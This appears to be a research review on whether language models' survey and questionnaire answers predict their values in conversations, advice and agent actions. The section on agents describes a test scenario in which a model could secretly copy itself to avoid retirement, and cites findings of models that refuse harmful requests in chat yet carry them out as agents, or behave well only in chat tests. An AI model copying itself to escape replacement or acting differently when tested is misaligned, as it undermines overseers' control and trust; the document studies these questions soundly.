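*LLM-GLOBE* (2024), a benchmark of cultural values, also describes free text as far more accurate than ratings. Chinese models appeared to give higher ratings than American ones on every cultural dimension, which may reflect how the models use a rating scale more than their values. The paper also reports that the free-text results were more plausible when compared with survey scores from people in the two countries. This is weaker support, because a model's values needn't resemble those of people in the country where it was developed.

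Results from free text also depend on the format and scoring. The number of arguments changed the value rankings in Nair and Wang's study, and the scoring method changed how many values Chetvergov and colleagues found. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) summarises Shen and colleagues' comparison of three ways to measure a model's values: single-token probabilities, whole-sequence probabilities and open-ended text. All three were sensitive to changes in the prompt. According to Didenko and colleagues, whole-sequence probabilities were the most robust.

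Long answers are therefore better evidence than survey answers for predicting other long answers, but only if the prompts resemble what users ask. They do not give a clearer view of a single position that the survey measures badly. Nair and Wang's instruction to order arguments by preference loses some of this advantage because it makes the prompts less like what users ask. So does the demand for a clear stance in Röttger and colleagues' tests, where many positions reversed.

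## Whether positions hold over a conversation

A model usually answers a survey item in a prompt that contains little else. In a conversation, the user may reveal her values, object to a reply or change her mind about what she wants. Because the model generates each reply from the whole conversation up to that point, its position can shift between turns even if it would give the same survey answer in a new session.

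Suppose a model disagrees with a survey statement that citizens should come first for jobs. When it advises the employer choosing between a citizen and a recent immigrant, it first tells her to ignore nationality, but ten messages later it recommends the citizen. This could happen for at least three reasons.

- Yielding: she kept repeating that citizens should come first, without giving a new reason, and the model gave in.
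- Adaptation to new facts: she mentioned that the immigrant's work permit runs out in two months.
- Decay of an instruction: the company that runs the chatbot had told it to stress equal treatment, and the instruction lost its influence as the conversation grew longer.

Only yielding is clear evidence against using the survey answer to predict the model's advice. If the permit explains the change in advice, the model may be applying the same value to a different case. If an instruction lost its effect during the conversation, the early advice reflected the company's wishes, and the later advice may be closer to what the model would say by default.

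### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues examined 700,000 conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude models from one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values in each conversation, and human reviewers judged these labels accurate 98.8 per cent of the time.

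In this study, a value is any normative consideration that guides a reply. For example, if a user complains that her job doesn't suit her, advice to reshape the role counts as "personal agency" and advice to learn new skills counts as "professional growth". The researchers counted a user's values only when the user stated them outright.

They found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9) and transparency (17.4), which are not what questionnaires written for people mainly ask about. Many of the rarer values depended on the task. To measure this, the researchers compared how often a value occurred in a task (O) with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated (E):

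r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

where p and q are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose that, of 10,000 recorded values, 100 are "healthy boundaries" and 200 come from relationship advice. Chance alone would put 2 of the 100 in relationship advice. If the actual number is 30, r is about 20, far above the study's significance threshold of 4.33. But "healthy boundaries" would still make up only 15 per cent of the values in relationship advice, so a high r doesn't mean that a value is typical of a task.

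The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify how each reply treated the user's values. Reframing here means acknowledging the user's concern while suggesting another way to look at it. The right-hand column leaves out conversations where the user expressed no values.

| Response to the user's values | All subjective conversations | Those with values to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
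| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Strong support was most typical of personal and expressive writing, where users valued things like community building. Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user might stress self-improvement or physical attractiveness and Claude would respond with emotional validation. Strong resistance came mostly when users asked for harmful, explicit or unethical content, such as hacking techniques.

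The high rate of support is not evidence that Claude yields to users. The value users stated most often was authenticity, which came up most in marketing copy, fiction and career materials. Claude can help a user write marketing copy that sounds authentic without changing its position on anything. In 20.1 per cent of supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. The method does not record who expressed it first, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether such mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic.

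The study describes the values in Claude's replies but does not compare them with survey scores. The researchers doubt that a score for a trait such as extraversion is very informative about a language model, but their data can't show whether they are right. The results do suggest that a single score per value would leave out a lot. A model might reframe a user's wish for self-improvement in a conversation about mental health but support it when the user asks for a training plan.

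### What the user reveals

Experiments can show more about why replies change, because the researcher controls what the user reveals. *Framing the Narrative* put questions on ten contentious political topics to ten models. It varied the question's vocabulary, its premise, or a short description of the user to see whether replies shifted towards the user's apparent side, which it calls ideological mimicry.

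When two versions of a question about the same policy used different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", the models' stances differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, averaged over all the models and over multiple-choice and free-text answers. When the versions had opposing premises, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow, the stances differed by 1.14 points.

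In the seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, changing the vocabulary reversed the side the model took in 24.0 per cent of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8 per cent of free-text pairs. For the three closed models, the figures were 7.3 and 1.2 per cent. Multiple choice may therefore exaggerate how easily a user's wording can reverse a model's position in ordinary text. Premises in the question had larger effects in free text than in multiple choice for eight of the ten models, perhaps because written replies tend to discuss them.

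Descriptions of users accompanied only the multiple-choice questions. A user's stated ideology changed the answers far more than race, gender, age or education did. The gap between a model's answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). Törnberg and Schimmel also found that answers shift when the asker states a party affiliation.

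These tests can partly distinguish yielding to the user from adapting to new facts. A user's ideology is not evidence about gun control or abortion, so shifting towards that ideology is hard to defend as a response to the facts. The same is largely true of vocabulary, although a word like "illegal" also describes the people concerned. Premises are more ambiguous, since a real strain on hospitals would be relevant to immigration policy. However, each test consisted of a single message, so the model had no earlier position to abandon and no earlier instruction whose effect could fade.

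The study also roughly tests whether multiple-choice answers carry over to free text. The open-weight models' matched scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 per cent of cases. Some of this agreement may arise because the model follows the same cue in both formats.

Users rarely list their attributes, so a chatbot often has to infer who they are from what they have said. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, tested whether models answer differently when they have to infer these attributes than when they are given them. They had GPT-4o play 1,000 users seeking career advice, each with a known age, job and education. Six open models then answered 18 questions from the Value Survey Module, a questionnaire on cultural values, once after reading a user's profile and once after reading the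 user's conversation.

In both formats, answers differed more between users who were further apart in age or education. But a model's two sets of answers for the same user were hardly closer than sets for two users paired at random. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance was 0.276 of a step between options in both cases. For QwQ-32B, the most consistent model, which reasons at length before answering, it was 0.112 for the same user, 10 per cent less than the 0.125 for random pairs.

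Even this small advantage comes from a lenient measure, which compares only how often each option number appears across the 18 questions, so a model that swapped its answers to two questions would still count as perfectly consistent. The survey answers these models give when shown a written profile of a person therefore poorly predict even the survey answers they would give at the end of a conversation with that person.

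### When the model and the user pull in opposite directions

Researchers have to score a position turn by turn to find out whether it lasts. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) scored ten-turn conversations this way between an assistant and a second language model playing the user. The assistants were Qwen3 14B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. In five scenarios self-direction conflicted with security, and in another five universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) conflicted with power. The researchers gave instructions to promote one of the two values to the user alone, to both models or to neither, and treated both values as legitimate.

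They scored the model's internal signals, not its text. For this they trained a linear probe, a formula that estimates how strongly each of Schwartz's values is present, on texts already labelled with those values. The score at turn t is

A(t) = z(a, t) − z(b, t)

where z is a value's standardised probe score, a is the value the models generally favoured without instructions and b is the opposing value. The average of A over the ten turns gives the overall lean, and A(10) − A(1) gives the drift.

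Without instructions, all three models leaned towards universalism over power and towards self-direction over security. When only the user promoted a value, the assistant tended to follow the user. When the assistant and the user were instructed to promote opposite values, the value that the models favoured by default prevailed on average in 39 of 48 comparisons, regardless of which side promoted it.

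A survey that measured this default lean accurately could therefore help predict whose values prevail in a conversation. Liscio and colleagues did not give the models a survey, so their experiment does not show whether one would have detected the lean.

The lean may not be enough for a prediction, because some models are much easier to move than others. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, instructed ten models to answer single questions as a person who slightly or strongly values or rejects something. Grok-4 and Gemma 3 moved a long way in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their defaults on benevolence and universalism even when told to reject these values strongly. In one example, Phi-4 had to answer as someone who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them. Asked whether to give up a luxury to donate to charity, it suggested dividing the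 money. Two models with the same survey scores could react very differently to a persistent user if prompts move them by such different amounts.

A small change between two turns could also easily come from the scoring. The probes detected fairly well whether a text expressed a value, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the researchers did not check them against human judgements of the conversations. Scores from LLM judges can be unreliable too. Kim and colleagues had several models rate how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. The models disagreed about the direction 48 per cent of the time, and 29 per cent of the time with a method based on ranking texts against each other.

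### Instructions that fade

An average over ten turns can hide a position that the assistant expresses only at the start. In one set of conversations, Liscio and colleagues instructed Qwen3 to promote self-direction while the user pushed for security. The assistant's score was 2.10 in the first turn and between about 0.1 and 0.4 after that. Its average was still positive, so the result counted as a win for self-direction.

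The other conditions suggest that pressure from the user explains only a small part of the assistant's almost immediate shift. The table shows Qwen3's drift in the same five scenarios, with instructions given through the system prompt.

| Assistant promotes | User promotes | Change from turn 1 to turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | No instruction | −0.87 |
| No instruction | Self-direction | −0.70 |
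| No instruction | Security | −1.18 |
| Self-direction | Self-direction | −1.39 |
| Self-direction | Security | −1.96 |

The score fell by 0.87 even when neither side had an instruction. None of the three explanations fits this well. The opening message, the same in every run, presented the dilemma, and Qwen3 responded with a strong expression of self-direction. The conversation may then have moved on to practical matters that called for less talk of values.

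The instructed assistant's score fell 0.57 points more when the user opposed self-direction than when the user supported it, and the uninstructed assistant's fell 0.48 points more. But the instructed assistant's score fell by 1.39 points even when the user supported self-direction, and yielding to an opponent can't explain that. Some of the fall may have occurred because the instruction's effect weakened, and some because the score started very high.

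Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer case of decay. In the conflicts between universalism and power, the researchers told both the user and the assistant to promote power, which the model did not favour by default. The assistant moved towards power for three or four turns, then moved back, and was leaning towards universalism again by turn 7. The score rose by 1.15 between the first and last turns. It rose by only 0.18 when the same kind of user talked to an uninstructed assistant, so the user pushing less hard over time is probably not the main cause.

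Reminders helped in this case. An LLM judge checked each reply and added a corrective instruction when the assistant strayed from its assigned value. The assistant then kept favoring power until the end of the conversation. In the conflicts between self-direction and security, however, reminders did no better than a single instruction at the start. Changing the model's internal signals directly made such reversals less common, but in some directions it made the text repeat in loops.

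Giving an instruction only to the assistant would show more directly how quickly the instruction fades when the user isn't pressing for a change. The experiment also can't show when the assistant is adapting to new facts, because the user model wrote its own messages after the first and could introduce details that justified a change. Yielding is easiest to isolate in tests such as Kocielnik and colleagues' moral dilemmas, where the user only suggests the opposite answer.

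### Personas built from survey answers

A model asked to play a person with given survey answers may fail from the start to express that person's values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 personas from World Values Survey respondents. Ten of each respondent's answers determined the persona's position on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each persona also had demographic details and a randomly assigned communication style.

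GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B played the personas in private online discussions about subjects such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers. Each persona took part in about six discussions on average. After each one, the researchers stored a summary, including any change in the persona's values, and added it to the prompt for the next. An LLM judge then compared the values each persona expressed with its assigned profile. The table uses the study's stricter criterion, under which a balanced position does not count as expressing an assigned leaning.

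| Model | Profile expressed in first two discussions | Drift afterwards | Profile expressed without demographic details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.0% |

Most personas did not express their assigned values in the first two discussions, which is the "failure" in the title. Few of them showed "drift", meaning a change after those discussions.

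Other parts of the prompt seem to have interfered with the assigned values from the beginning. In a smaller test with 82 personas, GPT-4o and Gemini expressed those values much more often when the researchers removed the demographic details, as the last column shows. When the persona had a persuasive communication style, the odds of failure were more than three times as high for Gemini and Gemma, and five times as high for GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that telling a model to persuade leads it to use generic arguments instead of ones that suit the persona.

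The low drift is limited evidence that personas keep their values, because drift was measured by comparing the first two discussions with the whole history. Discussions averaged almost ten turns, so the first two contain roughly as many turns as two of Liscio and colleagues' conversations. A persona that expressed its values in the opening messages and lost them by the fifth turn could count as having failed from the start rather than as having drifted. The whole history also includes the first two discussions, which make up about a third of an average history, so the comparison understates any later change.

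Few individual personas drifted, but the group's overall values ended up far from the survey data. The share of personas with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8 per cent at the start to 13.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 7.7 per cent for Gemini and 6.6 per cent for Gemma by the end. The share with traditional and survival values rose from 10.3 per cent to 18.4, 37.2 and 39.2 per cent respectively. A study of public opinion based on these discussions would find too few moderates, even though the personas came from real respondents.

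Like the results for Serapio-García and colleagues' personas, these results don't show whether a model's own survey answers predict how it converses. Asking the personas the ten survey questions again would have been useful. If they had given the assigned answers but still argued for other values, their survey answers would clearly have failed to predict their arguments. If they had also got the survey answers wrong, the problem would have been the persona prompt.

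Companies that design chatbot personalities face the same uncertainty. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that self-report questionnaires have become a popular way to check these designs, despite serious doubts about their validity. They add that conversations with chatbots have become more open-ended and harder to evaluate. People who talk to the chatbot can provide a more relevant test, because they see how it behaves over many turns.

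## Whether survey answers predict advice and decisions

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually have a choice to make, and the reply often favours one option, so researchers can compare a model's survey answers with its recommendations. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, by a team mainly from Google Research, compared how 25 models rated questionnaire statements with the advice they gave in situations based on the same statements. The study is one of the largest tests of survey answers in decision support, where a model advises someone on a choice.

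### From a questionnaire statement to a request for advice

The researchers began with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that make no sense as advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the remaining 155 as recommendations a model might make. For example, a statement about being future-oriented became "I recommend that a person should be future oriented."

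Rewriting the survey item to state what a person should do removes an ambiguity. Suppose a model agrees that it puts itself in other people's shoes, and a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. The model could put itself in the user's shoes and recommend sleep, or in the friend's and recommend helping. The rewritten item, that a person should put themselves in the other person's shoes, clearly favours helping the friend.

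Gemini 3 then turned each statement into short requests for advice. In one example, a user has enough savings either to pay the maximum into a pension for a few years or to spend a year travelling. Choosing the pension supports the statement about the future, while choosing to travel opposes it and counts as impulsive.

Three people checked that every scenario posed a real dilemma and that one action suggested agreement with the statement and the other disagreement. A single objection was enough to remove a scenario, and about 8 per cent were removed. When the researchers deliberately paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, 87 per cent failed, so the checks did catch bad items. For each of the 2,262 remaining scenarios, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the action they thought preferable.

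The models replied to each request in their own words, 20 times per scenario. An LLM judge decided whether each reply recommended one action, the other or neither. A reply that recommended the year of travel counted as impulsive even if it also discussed the drawbacks. The researchers reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and found no errors.

This design avoids the mismatch between broad traits and narrow tasks because every scenario tests a particular statement. The scores are also averages over many scenarios.

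### Low self-ratings and impulsive advice

All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a 1-to-7 scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. For all four traits, the self-ratings often failed to predict how the models' advice ranked.

The comparison uses only scenarios on which fewer than 70 per cent of the annotators agreed, because in a clear-cut case a model may recommend what almost anyone would, whatever its general tendency. For example, a model that usually recommends seeing the other person's side might advise against it when that person's view is harmful. This would look like a mismatch but reveal little about the model. The link between ratings and advice was even weaker across all the scenarios, so the restriction didn't create the gap between them.

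But the restriction does affect what "more than half the time" means. People were divided over these scenarios, so a model that recommends the impulsive action in 55 per cent of them may be hardly more impulsive than the annotators, many of whom might also call themselves careful. The rate also depends on how tempting Gemini made the impulsive options. So a low self-rating doesn't clearly contradict a rate just above one half.

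The failure to rank the models is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on where either scale has its midpoint. Ratings were also a poor guide within individual models, where some trends were negative. The researchers took these trends as a sign that the ratings predict little, rather than as evidence of a stable inverse relationship.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* concludes that self-reports can't forecast concrete behaviour. The accompanying blog post is more cautious, mentioning "potential limitations" of self-reports and leaving the wider debate open.

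The advice also differs from ordinary advice because the researchers told the models, which often hedge over dilemmas, to commit to a single course of action. The results show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but not how often it would take a side without that instruction. A model free to hedge might tell the user with the savings that both plans are reasonable, or that she could travel for three months and invest the rest.

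Some of the advice was poor in ways that an average rating would not show. One user had found a cheap trip to Iceland in a sale ending in five minutes, but hadn't checked her savings or work schedule. All ten annotators preferred to wait. Grok 4 told her to book, because "life's too short to miss out on dream opportunities over minor uncertainties". The leading models nearly always agreed with the annotators when they were unanimous, but agreed with the majority only about four times in five when it was 80 to 90 per cent. Smaller models often did little better than chance.

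### The same advice where people disagree

The study also tests population match in advice. For each scenario, the researchers calculated

misalignment = |share of people who prefer an action − share of replies that recommend it|

If the annotators split five to five and a model recommends the same action in all 20 replies, the misalignment is 50 percentage points, the maximum for an even split. Many models came close to this.

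Where people split evenly, a model still gave its more common answer in more than 91 per cent of its repeated replies. A model that tossed a fair coin for each of its 20 replies would average only about 59 per cent, which is above 50 because 20 tosses rarely split exactly evenly.

Different chatbots would often give the same recommendation. The researchers also pooled one reply from each of ten models, each from a different series, and found agreement of about 83 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent for ten coin tosses.

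Even the leading models still differed in how often they favoured empathy, assertiveness and the other traits in the scenarios that divided people. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, used more than 300,000 requests that set one principle against another and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had distinct priorities. Because those requests all involved such conflicts, the models could differ on them and still give similar advice on many everyday dilemmas.

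It is less obvious that a model's advice should match the population. The Google researchers argue on grounds of fairness that a model's responses should reflect the variety of human views. That makes sense for a model that simulates public opinion, but a model giving advice would have to recommend the pension to one user and the trip to the next, even if their circumstances were identical. It could reflect the disagreement better by telling both users that the choice is close.

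The instruction to commit discouraged that kind of reply. The study therefore shows that models don't vary their recommendations as people do, but it doesn't show that they would hide the disagreement from users. If they did hide it, everyone with the same dilemma would probably hear the same one-sided case, whether or not it changed their decisions.

### Choosing between described actions

The size of the gap between models' stated values and their actions depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduced ValueActionLens, which combines 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory with 12 countries and 11 topics to make 7,392 cases. One case, for example, is about loyalty in religious life in the United States. For each case, a model rates its agreement with the value in one task and, in another, chooses between two ready-made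 actions, one that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight prompts for each task.

Shen and colleagues' main measure is an F1 score for how well a model's stated disagreement with a value matches its choice of an action against that value. The score ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and they describe the gap between stated values and actions as substantial. However, the stated value and the chosen action conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The F1 score can be low even when conflicts are this rare because the models agreed with most values, and the score leaves out cases where the answer and the action both support the value.

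The table shows the cases for GPT-4o-mini. Shen and colleagues report the two counts of conflicting cases, 729 and 415. The other two counts are estimates based on the model's F1 score.

| GPT-4o-mini's stated view | Chose the action against the value | Chose the action for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the value | about 740 | 729 |
| Agreed with the value | 415 | about 5,510 |

The stated views do carry information about the models' choices. When GPT-4o-mini disagreed with a value, it chose the action against it about half the time, compared with 7 per cent of the time when it agreed. But using these views to predict every choice would produce 1,144 errors, barely fewer than the roughly 1,155 from always predicting the action that expresses the value. For GPT-3.5, a similar estimate suggests that always predicting that action would produce about 190 errors, compared with 1,421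 from using the stated views, because the model almost always chose it.

Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In a case about work in India, a model disagreed with the value of social power but chose an action in which someone makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces a timetable. A person could reject social power and still think a manager should do these things.

The match also varied by country. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, so a developer who checked only American cases would overestimate how well the survey predicts the model's behavior for the Philippines.

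The second task is close to a survey because the model chooses from ready-made actions. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may oversimplify real decisions and suggest extending the method to free text and dialogue. Their results are better evidence about whether a model's answers to two kinds of fixed-choice question agree than about what it would tell a user.

### Reference letters, housing and moral advice

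In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three psychological tests and paired each test with one task that people might give a chatbot.

| Test | What it measures | Task | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Hostile and protective attitudes to women | Writing reference letters for men and women | Differences in gender-stereotyped words |
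| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | A form of prejudice against Black people | Recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users | Whether white users are sent to better-off areas |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Care, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity | Advising on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work | Whether the advice supports the value at stake |

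Jung and colleagues found that none of the tests predicted behaviour in its corresponding task. Some of the correlations for sexism and racism were negative, ranging from weak to strong. In those cases, models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in their letters or recommendations.

One possible explanation is that sexism is easier to recognise in the survey statements than in the letters. Models may have learned to reject a statement such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", but a request for a letter for a 20-year-old student called Kelly contains nothing obviously sexist. Calling her warm and helpful may be fair, and the bias appears only when someone compares many letters for men and women. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar contrast when models said they would sort words without bias and then sorted them in stereotyped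 ways.

This could explain why the tests failed to predict behaviour, but not why some correlations were negative. With 17 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance could account for the weaker ones. Several of the models also come from the same families, which makes the sample less informative than 17 unrelated models would be. Alternatively, larger models may both reject sexist statements more firmly and write more elaborate letters with more gendered words. The two scores would then be negatively correlated even if neither affected the other.

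The negative correlations are therefore too uncertain for a developer to assume that a low sexism score means biased letters, but the study doesn't support treating a low score as evidence of fair letters either. The moral questionnaire was no better at predicting behavior in its task, which was the closest to decision support.

The principle of correspondence might explain the mismatch in these tests, because a general statement about women doesn't mention the particular letter or student. It is a less convincing explanation for the self-ratings in the Google study, because the researchers wrote each scenario to test a particular statement. Nie and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on survey ratings can shift its verdicts on everyday conflicts, but these two studies tested whether the answers models already give predict their advice.

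### When the model acts for the user

A chatbot advising the owner of a small firm can only recommend which of her two applicants to hire, but an agent could do much more of the hiring itself. An agent is a language model inside software, called a scaffold, that feeds it information, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. With access to the firm's email, an agent might read every application, rank the candidates and send the invitations.

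Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about hypothetical situations are unlikely to reflect what an agent built on that model would do. They point to four differences between the two.

- Inputs: a questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences and usually states the facts that matter. An agent has to find them among emails, files and messages.
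- Available actions: a questionnaire typically offers a few options. An agent combines many small steps, each of which may look harmless, into a course of action that no one listed for it.
- Environment: a survey answer usually ends the exchange. An agent sees the results of each step and adjusts the next one.
- Processing: the scaffold can prompt the model to plan and reason, and can give it a memory of earlier work.

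In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. The corresponding agent receives messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade and a list of files. No one tells the agent that the upgrade will replace it or suggests making a copy. It would have to notice both things itself, and an agent that missed either one would behave safely even if the same model answered yes in the questionnaire.

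Some of their evidence concerns ability more than values. They cite a scaffold that raised success in a number puzzle from about 7 to 74 per cent. This shows that a scaffold can greatly change what a model achieves, but not that it changes which outcomes the model favours. Other studies they cite are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

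These findings are good evidence that a developer can't assume an agent will behave as the model does in chat, but survey answers may still predict something about agents. Even if every model refuses less often as an agent, the models that refuse most in chat could still refuse most as agents. A survey that got this ranking right would help a developer choose between models, even if it badly underestimated how often each one causes harm.

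The four differences also don't rule out transfer. Questionnaires for people leave out most of the detail of real situations too, and psychologists still accept one for extraversion if its scores correlate with extraverted behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young ask for the same kind of evidence for language models. They call it an open empirical question whether survey answers carry over to agents, and accept that answers to future questionnaires might. Their argument implies that anyone who uses a survey to vouch for an agent must show that the answers predict the agent's behaviour.

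It also applies less to advice than to action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for specific, narrow risks in chat. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, the behaviour being studied is the text it writes, and there may be no tools or scaffold to change that text. The poor predictions in the Google study and in Jung and colleagues' work therefore need another explanation.

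Researchers differ on what counts as a questionnaire and what counts as behaviour. Nie and colleagues used the MACHIAVELLI text games to measure behaviour, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count those games as a questionnaire. A study can therefore report that survey answers carry over to behaviour when both of its measures are questionnaires by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's definition.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested conduct more directly than a survey does, by putting 24 models through 904 scenarios with simulated tools, conflicting instructions and pressure that built over several turns. Models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in the others. If this reflects a general tendency, a much shorter test might detect it. Researchers could find out whether a survey does by giving the same 24 models a questionnaire and comparing their answers with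 their scenario results.

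## Whether weak measurement explains the gap

Poor measurement could explain many of the weak links between survey answers and behaviour. If researchers measure either one badly, the two can correlate weakly even when models act much as they describe themselves. People can defend surveys on these grounds even if existing questionnaires don't work, as long as nobody has yet compared a good questionnaire with a good measure of behaviour.

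### How measurement could hide a link

Questionnaires written for people may measure something else in language models. Psychologists compare groups on a test only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that respondents with the same level of a trait answer alike whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed for AI, writes this condition as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

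where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the level of the trait and g is the group. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models violate it. Factor loadings, which express how strongly each answer reflects a trait, were substantially different for models and people. An item about being talkative might reflect extraversion in people but a habit of agreeing in models. The resulting score would then be a poor guide to lively writing, and a questionnaire about things models actually do might be a better one.

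The measure of behaviour may also be weaker than the questionnaire. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires predicted related outcomes better than a behavioural task did among French students in low-income schools. One round of a task captures a single moment, while a questionnaire covers someone's usual conduct. However, teachers' questionnaires about their students predicted outcomes best, so the result favours observers' reports more than self-reports.

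Models may simply not differ enough. Reliability depends on how large the real differences are compared with the noise:

reliability = variance of real differences / (variance of real differences + variance of noise)

The same amount of noise makes a measure less reliable when the real differences are smaller. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, reliability is 0.67 when the real differences have a variance of 1, but 0.17 when they have a variance of 0.1. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* describes this problem in research on people. Psychologists designed many laboratory tasks to produce the same effect in almost everyone, which leaves little variation between people to correlate with their traits. Language models could have the same problem if developers all train them to be polite and helpful.

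Finally, most studies include few models. With 25 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation extends about 0.4 in each direction.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random noise lowers a correlation by a predictable amount, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survey × reliability of behavioural measure)

For example, if the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation should be about 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.36. The survey would seem to account for 13 per cent of the variation in behaviour when it accounts for 36 per cent. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* showed this effect in real data from people. When the researchers used less of the data from each task, reliability fell and the correlations between tasks were lower on average.

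Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error. In *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, correcting for reliabilities of 0.46 to 0.66 would raise correlations from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The researchers still concluded that poor reliability couldn't be the only reason their correlations were low.

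This makes the defence of surveys testable. The correction can turn a moderate correlation into a strong one, but a correlation near zero stays near zero unless the measures are extremely noisy. The correction never makes a negative correlation positive.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras wrote his 300 items to test whether the gap arises because human concepts fit language models poorly. He started from 12 tendencies that earlier research had documented in language models, such as agreeing with users to please them, hedging and apologising. For each tendency, he wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios, each with four possible replies. The statements describe visible habits rather than feelings, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

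The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras then sorted the 240 rated statements using factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together into factors. He kept 100 of the statements, in five factors.

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user, with structure and enthusiasm.
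- Deference: keeping to instructions and withholding judgement.
- Boldness: taking creative risks and stating clear opinions.
- Guardedness: being cautious and ready to refuse.
- Verbosity: adding background, disclaimers and offers of help that the user didn't request.

The scores were highly repeatable. For every factor, scores from the first 15 runs correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or more. This fits the finding by Han and colleagues that training makes models' self-reports more stable. The factors also differed from the Big Five traits, with no correlation between a factor and a trait stronger than 0.53 in either direction.

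To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies, five from each model to each of 20 prompts. The prompts resemble ordinary chat. One user asks when the Roman Empire fell, another plans to boil an expensive steak, and a third wants a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. The 151 human raters read 300 of the replies and gave 906 sets of ratings, at least two for almost every reply. They rated statements such as "The AI provided more information than what was asked for," which measures verbosity. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set on the same statements, but none rated models from its own developer.

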